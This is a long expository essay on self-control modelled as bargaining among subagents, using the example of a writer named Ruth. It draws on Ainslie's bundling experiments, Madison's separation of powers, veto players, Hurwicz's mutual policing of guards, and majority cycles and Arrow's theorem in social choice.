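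Ainslie and Monterosso ran a similar experiment on eight rats. They measured how much immediate sugar water each rat valued as much as a larger amount three seconds later. All eight were more willing to wait when one choice settled three trials in a row. Rats are unlikely to have guessed what the experimenters wanted, so this is good evidence that bundling itself increases patience.

It is not evidence of self-prediction, because the procedure held the rats to their first choice. The same is true of the students who chose once for five occasions, because the experimenters enforced the series for them, as Ruth's brother does with the password. Only the third group had to rely on predicting their own choices, and their hint may also have suggested which answer the experimenters would admire. Reminding people of later choices could even weaken their self-control, since someone who expects to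 behave well tomorrow may feel freer to indulge today.

Later results were mixed. Hofmeyr and colleagues (2010) repeated the money experiment with students, half of whom smoked. According to Ainslie, both bundling and the hint made the smokers more patient, but neither affected the nonsmokers. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, lists four bundling experiments, three of which had positive results.

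In the earlier human experiments, bundling also increased the total money at stake, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this difference by dividing fixed totals of $500 and $1,000 into one, three or nine payments. Their 252 online participants became more willing to wait for the larger total when one choice covered several payments, and the effect was largest with nine. But the money was hypothetical, and participants again chose once for a whole series. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) also reports a bundling effect in cigarette smokers.

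These results count against a constant rate of discounting, but they don't show that Ainslie's curve is the right one. In the simple version, where any delay halves a reward's value, two late nights are worth 6 + 3, or 9, and two early ones are worth 5 + 5, or 10, so bundling reverses the choice there too. Ainslie accepts that such models can produce this result, but objects that they assume people are already patient over long delays, which he thinks a theory of self-control should explain.

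### Other explanations of willpower

Roy Baumeister and other psychologists have compared willpower to a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. Ainslie replies that people also show less self-control when they expect a demanding task, before they have used any strength. He adds that the comparison does not explain why someone can resist cigarettes but not food.

The philosophers Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen suggest that a resolute person keeps her plan by not reconsidering it. Ainslie agrees that this can work for a while, but replies that people sometimes reconsider a plan with the temptation in front of them and still keep it. The strength of this reply depends on how often that happens. If most successful self-control consists of avoiding temptation or refusing to think about it, the philosophers' explanation covers more cases than his.

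In another account, the psychologist Howard Rachlin suggests that people come to value a whole pattern of behaviour more than its separate parts, as they do a symphony. A recovered addict would then avoid drinking so as not to spoil her sobriety. Ainslie doubts that distaste for a broken pattern is strong enough to defeat an addiction.

Several economists divide the person into a farsighted planner and a shortsighted doer. This makes the planner an inner ruler, and Ainslie asks where it gets the power to restrain the doer. He also points out that the same motive can take either role. A desire for revenge may threaten someone's long-term friendships, but it also has to restrain the urge to strike too soon.

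Bratman objects to Ainslie's theory, and Scott-Kakures considers the objection still pressing. If Ruth stopped at eleven on Monday, she has evidence that she will stop on Tuesday, but it is not obvious that she has a reason to. She seems to be predicting her behaviour instead of deciding what to do. Ainslie could answer that stopping tonight protects her expectation of early nights later, and that she values this expectation. But if she expects to fail whatever she does tonight, she has no such expectation to protect. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a resolution survives than how someone with a long record of failure begins one.

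### Rigidity and compulsion

Ainslie and Monterosso warn that relying on personal rules can leave a person worse off, because a choice may come to matter more as a precedent than for its own results. Suppose the chapter is going so well that working late is worth 11, more than the 10 from a rested day. Ruth would gain 6 by carrying on. But if she believes that one late night would turn a month of early nights into late ones, she expects to lose 7.3, so she stops. She has no executive to grant her an exception that she can trust not to become a precedent.

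Rules also make lapses more harmful. To save her rule after a late Tuesday, Ruth might decide that she cannot stop when a chapter is going well. She would then expect to fail on such nights and stop trying. The rule also gives her a motive not to notice lapses, which is how money can disappear despite a strict budget.

Personal rules work best for things that are easy to count, so they can lead someone to neglect the rest. A person who makes it a rule to maximise her savings may become a miser. In Ruth, this bias would favour Work, because pages are easier to count than good evenings with friends. Ainslie and Monterosso think an occasional binge may even serve the long-term interests of someone whose rules have become too strict.

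### Successive selves and lasting subagents

If Ainslie is right, Ruth can keep a rule that no part of her has the power to impose. But the bargain he describes is between one person's motives at different times. On any night, Ruth would prefer a month of early nights to a month of late ones, and she is tempted to stay up only because the reward of doing so tonight is immediate.

The figures above assume that whoever controls Ruth at eleven values a rested day at 10. Suppose instead that Work is in control and values a rested day at only 5, for the extra pages it makes possible. Four early nights are then worth 6.42 to Work and four late ones 12.5, and a longer series would not reverse the order. Work can correct its impatience by considering the whole series, but doing so won't make it care about Health's swim.

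If Work runs late on a Tuesday, however, Health can punish it with a long swim, provided Health is willing to follow through. Ainslie's later selves don't have to punish anyone, because the lapse itself causes the loss of confidence.

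## Separation of powers, vetoes and mutual policing

Health is more likely to follow through if a late night threatens something of its own. James Madison relied on this kind of motive in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution. The constitution separated powers, dividing decisions among several bodies so that none could complete an important act alone. Madison distrusted limits that existed only on paper, which he called "parchment barriers", so he wanted each body to have both the means and a selfish reason to defend its share of power.

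### Offices worth defending

Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator's income and standing come from the senate, so he will resist a president who takes over its work, even if he cares little about liberty. Ruth could get a similar result by putting Health in charge of her mornings. A late night would spoil Health's hours, so Health would object to it whatever it thought of the rest of the Sunday plan.

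Madison's two conditions were that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and that they should not depend on one another for their pay. He allowed an exception for the appointment of judges, partly because judges with life tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also admitted that the branches could not be equally strong. Because the legislature dominates in a republic, he wanted to split it into two houses elected in different ways and to strengthen the executive.

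Separate offices do not stop a majority of citizens from using all of them to oppress the rest. One remedy is a power independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king. Madison thought this precarious, since the king might side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. He preferred a large country with so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would rarely form. Ruth can't copy this part of his plan because she has only three subagents, so any two that agree form a majority.

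### Joint consent

Ambitious officials may divide the gains of office among themselves instead of checking one another. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) argues that separation of powers prevents this and helps voters if the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and neither can set policy without the other. An earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, warns that separation can do harm if it creates a common-pool problem, in which several parties draw on one resource and each bears only part of the cost.

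A simplified example shows how both results can arise. Suppose a country can raise at most 90 in tax, and its voters want to spend 30 on roads. One official sets the tax and spends the money, and keeping his post is worth 30 to him. He could raise 90, pocket all of it and lose the next election. Voters can prevent this only by making good behaviour worth at least 90 to him, so they must let him keep 60 as well as his post, which leaves 30 for roads.

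If the job is divided into two posts worth 15 each, and each official can draw on the treasury without the other's consent, each can take everything the other leaves but has only 15 to lose. If the two officials are to keep *x* and *y*, the first will settle for *x* only if *x* + 15 is at least 90 − *y*. Together they must therefore keep at least 75, which leaves at most 15 for roads, and the voters are worse off than they were with one official.

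A different division works much better. One official sets the tax, the other proposes how to spend it, and the spending plan needs the consent of both. Voters re-elect both officials if the tax is 30 and all of it goes to roads. If the officials stole the 30, they would lose posts worth a combined 30, so they would gain nothing. If the tax-setter raised 90, he would lose his post, and the spender could then offer him almost nothing for his consent, so he does better to keep the tax at 30.

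This works only as long as the officials don't trust each other. If they can agree in advance to raise 90 and take 45 each, both do better than by keeping posts worth 15, and the voters are back where they started:

| Arrangement | Tax | Officials keep | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Two officials, each able to spend alone | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Two officials with opposed interests, who must both agree | 30 | 0 | 30 |
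| Two officials who share the proceeds, and must both agree | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Persson and Tabellini (1998) use a similar division between taxing and spending to compare two kinds of democracy. In their presidential system, politicians answer separately to voters, and different majorities can form on different questions. In their parliamentary system, a coalition must stay together to remain in power, so its members have less reason to compete. The model predicts higher taxes and more money for politicians in the parliamentary system. They also compare actual democracies and find strong evidence that presidential governments are smaller, other things being equal.

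But a government may also be small because it builds too little, as the model predicts. Suppose a road costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of three districts, or 1.8 in total. In the presidential system, the legislator who controls spending would rather send his own district a direct payment of 1 than build a road worth 0.6 to it. A parliamentary coalition of two districts counts a benefit of 1.2 and builds the road. We therefore can't tell from the evidence on size how much of the difference comes from less theft.

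Ruth's sleep is a common pool. Work can stay up until two, Company can stay out until one, and Health can get up at five to swim. Each gains from the hours it takes and bears only part of the resulting tiredness. Requiring Health's consent for late nights would help, because Health suffers from them and so has a reason to refuse. But this wouldn't protect Company if Work and Health agreed to trade late nights for long swims and give up the evenings with friends. Joint consent protects the parts whose consent the rules require, so Company would need a say too.

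### Vetoes on one line

A veto player is a party whose consent is needed to change the status quo. The political scientist George Tsebelis studied how the positions of veto players determine which changes are possible. In Ruth's case, suppose Company wants her to work 2 hours a day, Health 4 and Work 9, and each prefers hours closer to its own ideal. She now works 6 hours, and all three have a veto.

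Work rejects any reduction, while Company and Health reject any increase, so Ruth stays at 6 hours a day. She would also be stuck at any other figure from 2 to 9, because any change would move away from at least one of the three ideals. Only a status quo outside that range can change. If Ruth worked 11 hours a day, all three would want fewer, but Work, whose ideal is 9, would accept nothing below 7, because 7 and 11 are equally far from 9.

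Health's veto makes no difference here, because its ideal lies between the other two. A fourth subagent that wanted 7 hours would make no difference either, but one that wanted 12 would extend the protected range to 12. How hard a constitution is to change depends on how far apart the veto players' ideals are, so one with many vetoes can still be easy to change if their holders want much the same thing.

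These vetoes stop Company and Health from outvoting Work and cutting Ruth's working day to 4 hours. Ruth can therefore accept a contract that needs 6 hours a day, and the publisher can rely on her to keep to it. Similarly, a government that needs several parties' consent to change its tax laws can reassure an investor who would lose from a change.

The protection becomes a disadvantage when circumstances change. Suppose the publisher brings the deadline forward and each subagent's ideal rises by 3 hours, to 5, 7 and 12. Although all three ideals have risen, the current 6 hours still lies within their range, so Company, whose ideal is now 5, can block any increase. The ideals would have to rise by more than 4 hours from their original levels before all three would accept an increase. Even if they rose by 5, to 7, 9 and 14, Company would accept at most 8 hours, whereas a majority could move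 Ruth to 9.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the subagents disagree. If Ruth is already typing at eleven and needs all three subagents' consent to stop, Work can use its veto to keep her up late. If the computer locks at eleven and she needs their consent to unlock it, Health can use its veto to protect her sleep. A rule that gives every subagent a veto must therefore also specify the status quo, and whoever chooses the status quo may gain more than anyone with a veto.

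Madison had doubts about giving the executive an absolute veto over laws. He feared that a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested connecting the president with the weaker house of the legislature, to give that house a reason to support him against the stronger one.

Vetoes also make it harder to adopt a good rule. In *Institutional commitments and democracy* (1997), Sánchez-Cuenca argues that whatever makes a commitment difficult to break also makes it difficult to enter into. If Ruth had started at 3 hours a day, Company's veto would have prevented her from ever reaching 6. But a rule that is easy to adopt is also easy to change. An American law of 1985 required a balanced budget by 1991, but Congress changed the schedule of cuts in 1987, and the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

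### Guards in a circle

A veto restrains an official only if someone makes him respect it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every guard needs another guard above him, the series never ends. Hobbes stopped it with a sovereign whom nobody guards. Hurwicz gave the example of three guards in a circle. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.

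Hurwicz says the circle succeeds if watching a guard is enough to keep him honest. He does not say why a guard would watch, so this example adds payoffs. Suppose a treasury holds the money, an audit office watches the treasury, a court watches the audit office, and the treasury watches the court. Stealing raises the treasury's payoff by 3. Imposing a penalty lowers the payoff of the body that imposes it by 1 and the offender's by 4. Each body must penalise the one it watches if that body steals or fails to impose a penalty when it should.

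If the treasury steals alone, the audit office penalises it, and the treasury ends up with −1. The audit office loses 1 by imposing the penalty, but it would lose 4 if it didn't, because the court would penalise it for neglect. The court has the same reason to act, since the treasury would penalise it in turn. Even a treasury that has just stolen will penalise a neglectful court, as long as it expects a further penalty from the audit office for failing to do so. No body stands above the others, and each does its duty because it expects the others to do theirs. If they all expect neglect instead, none gains by being the only one to impose penalties, so it is also stable for no body to penalise another.

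Mutual policing in a circle fails if two of the bodies collude. Suppose the treasury gives the audit office 1 of the 3 it stole in return for looking away. The court should then penalise the audit office, but only the treasury would penalise the court for not doing so, and the treasury doesn't want the audit office penalised. The court therefore saves 1 by doing nothing, even though nobody has bribed it.

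Adding more guards doesn't solve this. The guard whom the thief is supposed to watch has nothing to fear, so he won't penalise the next guard for neglect. That guard then has nothing to fear either, and so on round the circle to the thief's accomplice.

The circle needs one body that gains by penalising offenders even when no other body is policing it. Suppose a body that imposes a penalty keeps 2 of the 4 that the offender loses. Imposing the penalty costs it 1, so it gains 1 overall. The court will now penalise the audit office even without a threat from the treasury. If the audit office ignored the treasury's theft, it would lose 4 to the court's penalty and forgo the 1 it could have gained by penalising the treasury. The treasury stole only 3, so it cannot compensate the audit office for this loss of 5.

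The treasury could still bribe both of the others. If neither expects a penalty for looking away, each gives up only 1 by doing it, and the treasury could pay each slightly more than 1 and keep almost 1 for itself. If the other two kept 3 of each penalty instead of 2, each would give up 2, and the two bribes would cost more than the treasury stole.

Hurwicz describes a real case in which rewards of this kind broke a chain of corruption. Members of an agency took bribes and passed part of the money to their supervisors, who passed part of it to theirs. Higher judicial officials organised a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. Hurwicz thinks these officials acted out of self-interest, because the operation helped their careers and protected them from blame. But rewards can also tempt officials to accuse innocent people, so somebody who receives no share of the penalty should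 decide whether an offence took place. Hadfield and Weingast's judge, who classifies acts but does not punish them, would suit this role.

Voters can also end the series of guards. They can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, and they have a reason to because they suffer from it. Hurwicz also believed that some people, whom he called intervenors, refuse bribes on principle and have enough influence to discourage others from taking them. He thought such people might be rare, but that well-run societies try to choose their judges from among them.

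He did not assume that an equilibrium needs no enforcement. Economists often consider only the moves that the rules allow. A player with no better legal move may still gain by cheating, so a game that is stable when only legal moves are counted may fail in practice. Ruth should also be careful about which moves she counts. Her plan might hold if Work could only stop at eleven or carry on, but fail if Work can also offer Company a free Thursday in exchange for its silence.

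Ruth's subagents could make a deal like the first bribe, in which Health tolerates late nights and Work tolerates long swims. If Company would have penalised them only for fear of a penalty from Work, it now has no reason to do so. As with mutual defence, Company will penalise them only if the late nights also harm Company itself.

### One party in several offices

Madison assumed politicians would identify with the body they served in. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes objected that political parties had changed this. A senator may owe more of his career to his party than to the Senate, and if the president belongs to the same party, the senator may gain by helping him. How strongly the branches compete then depends on whether different parties control them.

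This is the case in the last row of the table above, where two officials must agree but share the proceeds. The objection is strong because the separation of powers fails without anyone breaking a rule. Both branches remain legally independent and can still refuse consent.

Madison's defenders can reply, in part, that the division is still worth having. In the example, officials who belong to the same party half the time and otherwise have opposed interests keep 30 on average, compared with 60 for a single official. A constitution can also make it less common for one party to control both branches, by having them elected at different times and from different districts, or it can give the losing party powers of its own, such as the right to open investigations. Madison's first condition supports such measures, since a party that picks the candidates for both branches connects the appointments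 he wanted to keep separate.

One of Ruth's subagents could capture several offices. Suppose she has one habit of planning the week on Sunday, another of deciding whether a night counts as an exception, and a third of reviewing how the week went. If she plans by counting the pages left, allows exceptions when a chapter is going well, and judges the week by how much she wrote, all three habits serve Work's aim, even though they look like separate checks on Work. Dividing the functions restrains Work only if some of them serve other aims. For example, Health might decide on exceptions, and Company might review whether the evenings with friends took place.

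### Why anyone would keep the checks

In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson raises the more basic question of why the institutions that enforce a constitution should be any more stable than the promises in it. A majority strong enough to break a constitutional promise may also be strong enough to weaken the court that enforces it, so the common explanation that courts and separate branches make a constitution binding is incomplete. For example, Levinson asks why a popular president would accept limits on a war that he and most of the country thought necessary to save the Union.

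Madison's mechanism partly explains how a constitutional promise can hold. Judges and their staff have a reason to defend a court because they would lose their livelihoods if it were abolished, whereas nobody's livelihood depends on a written clause alone. They don't have to be able to defeat every attack. If a government would gain 3 by breaking a promise but lose 4 in overcoming the court's defenders, both the promise and the court survive. If an emergency raises the gain to 10, neither may survive. Sánchez-Cuenca adds that rules, unlike ropes, hold only while people expect them to hold, so even a court with many defenders can lose its power if they expect it to fall.

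Voters sometimes remove the checks meant to protect them. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011) give several Latin American examples. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru suspended congress by decree, and voters later approved a constitution that strengthened the presidency. New constitutions that gave presidents more power won 72% of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009.

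They argue that a president who can take little for himself is cheap to bribe. They imagine a poor majority that elects a president to redistribute income, and a rich minority that may be able to buy him off. Without checks, the president can both redistribute income and enrich himself, so the rich have little to offer him. With checks, he gets almost nothing from his office, and a modest bribe may persuade him to abandon the poor.

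Suppose redistribution is worth 20 to the poor, and a president without checks takes 8 of it, leaving them 12. With checks they get the full 20, unless the rich bribe the president, in which case they get nothing. The poor therefore do better without checks if the chance of a bribe is above 40%. Acemoglu and colleagues expect checks to be less common where the rich are well organised and inequality is high.

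The referendums fit this theory but do not establish it. Voters may have trusted a popular president, or cared more about other parts of the new constitution. Fujimori had also removed congress before holding any vote. But the cases support Levinson's doubt, because the checks lasted only as long as the people who could remove them preferred to keep them.

Ruth's subagents can amend their constitution on Sundays, so they could vote to abolish Health's control over late nights. Work needs only one ally to win that vote. Company may be easy to persuade if the present rules give it just two evenings a week, since Work could offer it a third. The following Sunday, Health could offer Company a fourth evening to restore the old rule, and Work could then offer Health a deal that excludes Company.

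## Majority cycles among subagents

Offers like these could go on indefinitely. Each new deal wins by two votes to one, and the subagent it leaves out can always offer one of the winners something better. This is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No option beats all the others, so a composite agent with such a cycle can keep voting without ever settling on one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the pattern in 1785.

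### Three plans for an evening

Suppose Ruth has a free Thursday evening and can write, have an early night or go out to dinner. Her subagents rank the plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Write | Early night | Dinner |
| **Health** | Early night | Dinner | Write |
| **Company** | Dinner | Write | Early night |

Each of these rankings makes sense. Work prefers an early night to dinner because Ruth writes better when she has slept. Health prefers dinner to writing because dinner ends by ten. Company prefers writing to an early night because finishing the chapter would free her weekend.

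Work and Company prefer writing to an early night, Work and Health prefer an early night to dinner, and Health and Company prefer dinner to writing. Whatever Ruth does, two of her three subagents would rather she did something else.

She could vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, but the plan that enters last would always win. If she starts with writing and an early night, writing wins and then loses to dinner. If she starts with an early night and dinner, the early night wins and then loses to writing. Agenda control, the power to decide which options the group compares and in what order, is therefore enough to choose the plan here.

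If the subagents look ahead, the controller needs a different voting order. Suppose Company saves dinner for the final vote. Work sees that writing would lose to dinner, Work's last choice, but that an early night would beat dinner. Work therefore votes with Health for the early night in the first round, and Company gets the plan it likes least. Company should have saved writing for the end and put dinner against an early night first. Since writing would beat an early night in the final but lose to dinner, a first-round vote for an early night is in effect a vote for writing. Health and Company both prefer dinner to writing, so dinner wins.

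### What Arrow's theorem adds

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of a certain kind has a serious drawback. He considered rules that combine the members' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and showed that none can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the members have.
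- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank those two.
- The rule is not a dictatorship, meaning that the outcome does not always follow the preference of one fixed participant.

Majority voting fails the second condition. A ruling goal that settled every dispute in Ruth would fail only the last. This gives Hobbes some support, but only if a mind must keep the other four conditions. Overruling a unanimous preference would be hard to justify, but a mind might do without any one of the remaining three. For instance, it could manage without the first if its subagents' rankings never formed a cycle.

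Giving up the fourth condition, independence, lets a rule consider how far apart a member ranks two options. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, illustrate this with an electorate in which 60% rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60 to 40. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so with 100 voters A gets 120 points and B gets 140. B wins because the minority puts C between B and A, which may mean that the minority feels more strongly than the majority. But if C drops out, A wins, so B's supporters have a reason to keep C on the list even though C has no chance of winning.

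The Borda count doesn't help Ruth on Thursday, because each plan gets three points. To break the tie, she would have to know how strongly each subagent prefers one plan to another. That requires a common scale for sleep, pages and friendship, which Kavka's account does not use.

The other possibility is to give up consistency and accept that a mind may sometimes choose in circles.

### Circles in one person's choices

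The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such circles in individuals. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

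X is better than Y on two of the three traits, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Of the 62 students, 17 preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The majority preferences of the whole class formed the same cycle, by votes of 39 to 23, 57 to 5 and 33 to 29.

Students who tossed a coin for each choice would also have produced about 15 circles, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. But only about half of those circles would have run in the same direction as the 17 observed, which all ran the same way. May proposed that these 17 students chose whoever was better on two traits out of three, which is equivalent to a majority vote among the traits. Most students chose differently. For example, 21 ranked the partners exactly by intelligence and 12 exactly by looks, so a single trait could have acted as dictator for them.

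Later evidence has not established that conflict between criteria makes people's preferences circular. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported circular choices between gambles in 1969, but people who waver can produce similar results, and May's data can't rule out this explanation either. Suppose Ruth has one consistent ranking each day, and it is Work's, Health's or Company's equally often. She will then prefer writing to an early night, an early night to dinner, and dinner to writing, each on two days out of three. If someone asks her about each pair on a different day, chosen at random, her answers will form a circle one time in three, although she never had a circular preference.

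### Two questions at once

The evening had only three possible plans. Cycles become harder to avoid when the subagents must settle two quantities together, such as how many hours a week Ruth spends on late work and how many on late evenings out. Write each plan as a pair of numbers in that order. Health's ideal is (0,0), Work's is (6,2) and Company's is (2,6), and each subagent prefers plans nearer to its ideal. The table gives the distance from each ideal to three plans:

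| Plan | Health | Work | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (3,3) | 4.24 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (3,1.5) | 3.35 | 3.04 | 4.61 |

Work and Company prefer (3,3) to (2,2), so (3,3) wins. Health and Work then prefer (3,1.5) to (3,3). But Health and Company prefer (2,2) to (3,1.5), so Ruth is back at the plan she started with.

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when no alternative can defeat a plan by majority vote. If an odd number of voters have different ideal points and each prefers plans nearer their own, the undefeated plan must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters' ideals must pair off on opposite sides of it. Ruth would meet this condition if Health's ideal were (4,4), halfway between Work's and Company's. Any move away from (4,4) would take the plan further from Health's ideal, and no move could bring it closer to both of the others.

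A slight change destroys this balance. If Health's ideal were (3.8,3.8), Health and Work would both prefer (3.9,3.8) to (4,4), and every plan would lose to some other plan in a majority vote. *Agenda manipulation*, an essay on these results, also notes that small changes in preferences can reopen an agenda to manipulation.

### How far the votes can travel

The political scientists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield studied majority voting when no plan is stable. McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters prefer plans closer to their ideal, a series of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other. Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a wide class of smooth preferences. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey showed that virtually all plans generally belong to a single cycle if preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences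 coincide locally.

Such a series can even end at a plan that everyone likes less than the one they started with, as McKelvey pointed out. Ruth's subagents can do this in four votes:

| Vote | Winning plan | Plan it beats | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5,5) | (2,2) | Work and Company |
| 2 | (6,0) | (5,5) | Health and Work |
| 3 | (0,0) | (6,0) | Health and Company |
| 4 | (7,7) | (0,0) | Work and Company |

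All three subagents would rather have (2,2) than (7,7), but they never vote on that choice.

These theorems show that such a path exists, but a committee will follow it only if somebody makes the right proposals in the right order. Not every plan can win the next vote, since (7,7) would lose unanimously in a direct vote against (2,2). The theorems also don't cover how voters behave when they can see where the agenda is going.

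### How one subagent can steer the rest

Suppose Work controls the agenda when Ruth's plan is (2,2). It proposes (5,5), which Company supports because it means more evenings out. Work then proposes (6,2), which Health supports because it is less tiring than (5,5). Work now has its ideal plan and ends the voting. Health and Company both prefer (2,2) to (6,2), but Work needed only one of them for each vote.

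The scheme works only if Company doesn't look ahead. If Company knew that (6,2) would come next, it would reject (5,5) and keep (2,2). Work must also be able to stop the voting, or Health and Company could immediately return to (2,2). In laboratory groups of five, letting the chair decide when to adjourn moved outcomes in the chair's favour and could more than triple the number of voting rounds.

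Even a skilful controller may find it hard to reach an extreme plan. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller measure this difficulty using a circle they call the "yolk". It is the smallest circle that touches every median line, where a median line is one with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. A plan can beat another only if it is at most twice the yolk's radius further from the yolk's centre than the other plan is. If the yolk is small, a controller therefore needs many votes to move far outwards, but moving inwards is easier. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably produce outcomes near the centre.

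This gives Ruth little protection. Her yolk, the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by the three ideal points, has a radius of about 1.75, so a winning plan can lie up to 3.5 further from the centre than the plan it replaces. Work's ideal is only 3.3 from the centre, so it counts as central by this measure.

### When preferences prevent cycles

Cycles disappear if the options can be arranged along a line so that each subagent likes them less the further they lie from its favourite in either direction. In the earlier dispute over daily working hours, Company wanted 2, Health 4 and Work 9. Health's 4 beats every other figure by majority vote, because Company votes with Health against anything higher and Work votes with Health against anything lower. Thursday's three plans cannot be arranged this way, because the middle plan would have to be nobody's last choice, and each plan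 is some subagent's last choice.

Coin tosses can bring the cycle back, though. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* shows that a consistent majority ranking can become circular when voters may also choose random mixtures of the options. Suppose Ruth can spend a free day working, resting or seeing friends, and the subagents value these as follows:

| | Working | Resting | Seeing friends |
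|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Health** | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| **Company** | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Resting beats both of the other plans. But a coin toss between working and seeing friends is worth 5 on average to Work and to Company, so they prefer it to resting. Work and Health prefer a full day's work to the toss, and resting beats working. So the majority preferences of Ruth's subagents can form a cycle even when their rankings fit along a line, unless they rule out gambles.

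With two dimensions, the outcome depends heavily on how each subagent judges distance. The figures above used straight-line distance. *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (2009) considers people who use city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. The plan made of the middle value on each dimension can then be stable. In Ruth's case this plan is (2,2), which is 4 away from all three ideals. The plan (3,3) is also 4 away from Work's and Company's ideals, so they no longer have a reason to switch to it, and no other plan can win a majority against (2,2) either. Research on perception gives some support to city-block distance, but a small departure from it can allow distant plans to win.

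### How often real votes form cycles

Even random rankings rarely produce a cycle in a small group. Three voters ranking three options each have six possible rankings. Whatever ranking the first voter has, a cycle requires the other two to have its two rotations, one each (BCA and CAB if the first is ABC). The chance of this is 2/6 × 1/6 = 1/18, or about 5.6%. It rises to about 8.8% in a very large electorate, and further with more options.

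Van Deemen (2014) surveyed studies of real votes in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and still considered the practical importance of cycles unsettled. A few cycles were known, including one that Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) found in a poll of Danish voters on their preferred prime minister and reported in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*.

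Barbaro and Kurella have since examined surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which more than 424,000 people rated parties or candidates. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared the options in pairs. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared once they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) formed a cycle.

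They think this is because voters largely rank parties by their distance on a left-right scale. Voters don't have to do this perfectly, as long as few of them rank the middle party last. In the Netherlands in 2017, fewer than 20% of respondents put the centrist party D66 last when comparing it with one party to its left and one to its right, and about 80% had rankings that fit the left-right scale.

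Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, used ballots on which voters had ranked the options themselves:

| Votes | Number | Share in which one option beat all others |
|---|---|---|
| American elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

One of the two American exceptions was a school board election in Oakland in 2022. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

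The online polls are less reassuring, though ties account for some of the cases without a winner. The polls that had a winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots. Results also vary widely by subject. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), one option beat all the others in 86% of the rankings overall, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option tied with at least one rival but lost to none, and in the remaining third or so, every option lost to at least one other.

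National elections are probably a poor guide to Ruth, because her subagents want different things and no left-right scale orders their aims. They also often have to divide a fixed number of hours, which always allows cycles. Whatever the division, the other two can outvote any subagent that has a share and split its hours between them.

### Committees in the laboratory

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott tested majority rule on small committees whose members had fixed and conflicting preferences. When a stable point existed, it predicted the committees' choices better than any of the other theories they tried. When none existed, the outcomes were still more predictable than some of the theory had suggested. They also found considerable differences between committees that played for high stakes and those that played for much lower ones, which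 is a reason to be careful about experiments with little at stake.

Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, gave members preferences without using money, and stable points again predicted the choices fairly well. Those committees decided once, but Ruth's subagents meet every week. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of the original arrangements of ideal points but had each committee decide repeatedly. The committees' choices moved away from the stable point over time, although choices were still not noticeably more or less stable when no such point existed. A stable point may therefore protect Ruth's plan less over many Sundays than the early experiments suggest, but she needn't expect chaos without one.

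Part of the explanation may be that changing a plan takes effort. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, discuss how the effort of assembling a new majority can protect an existing one. From (3,3), no two of Ruth's subagents can both get more than 0.54 closer to their ideals. If the effort of a change is as bad for each supporter as 0.6 of extra distance, (3,3) survives. The same effort would not protect (2,2), because Work and Company could each get 1.17 closer by moving to (4,4).

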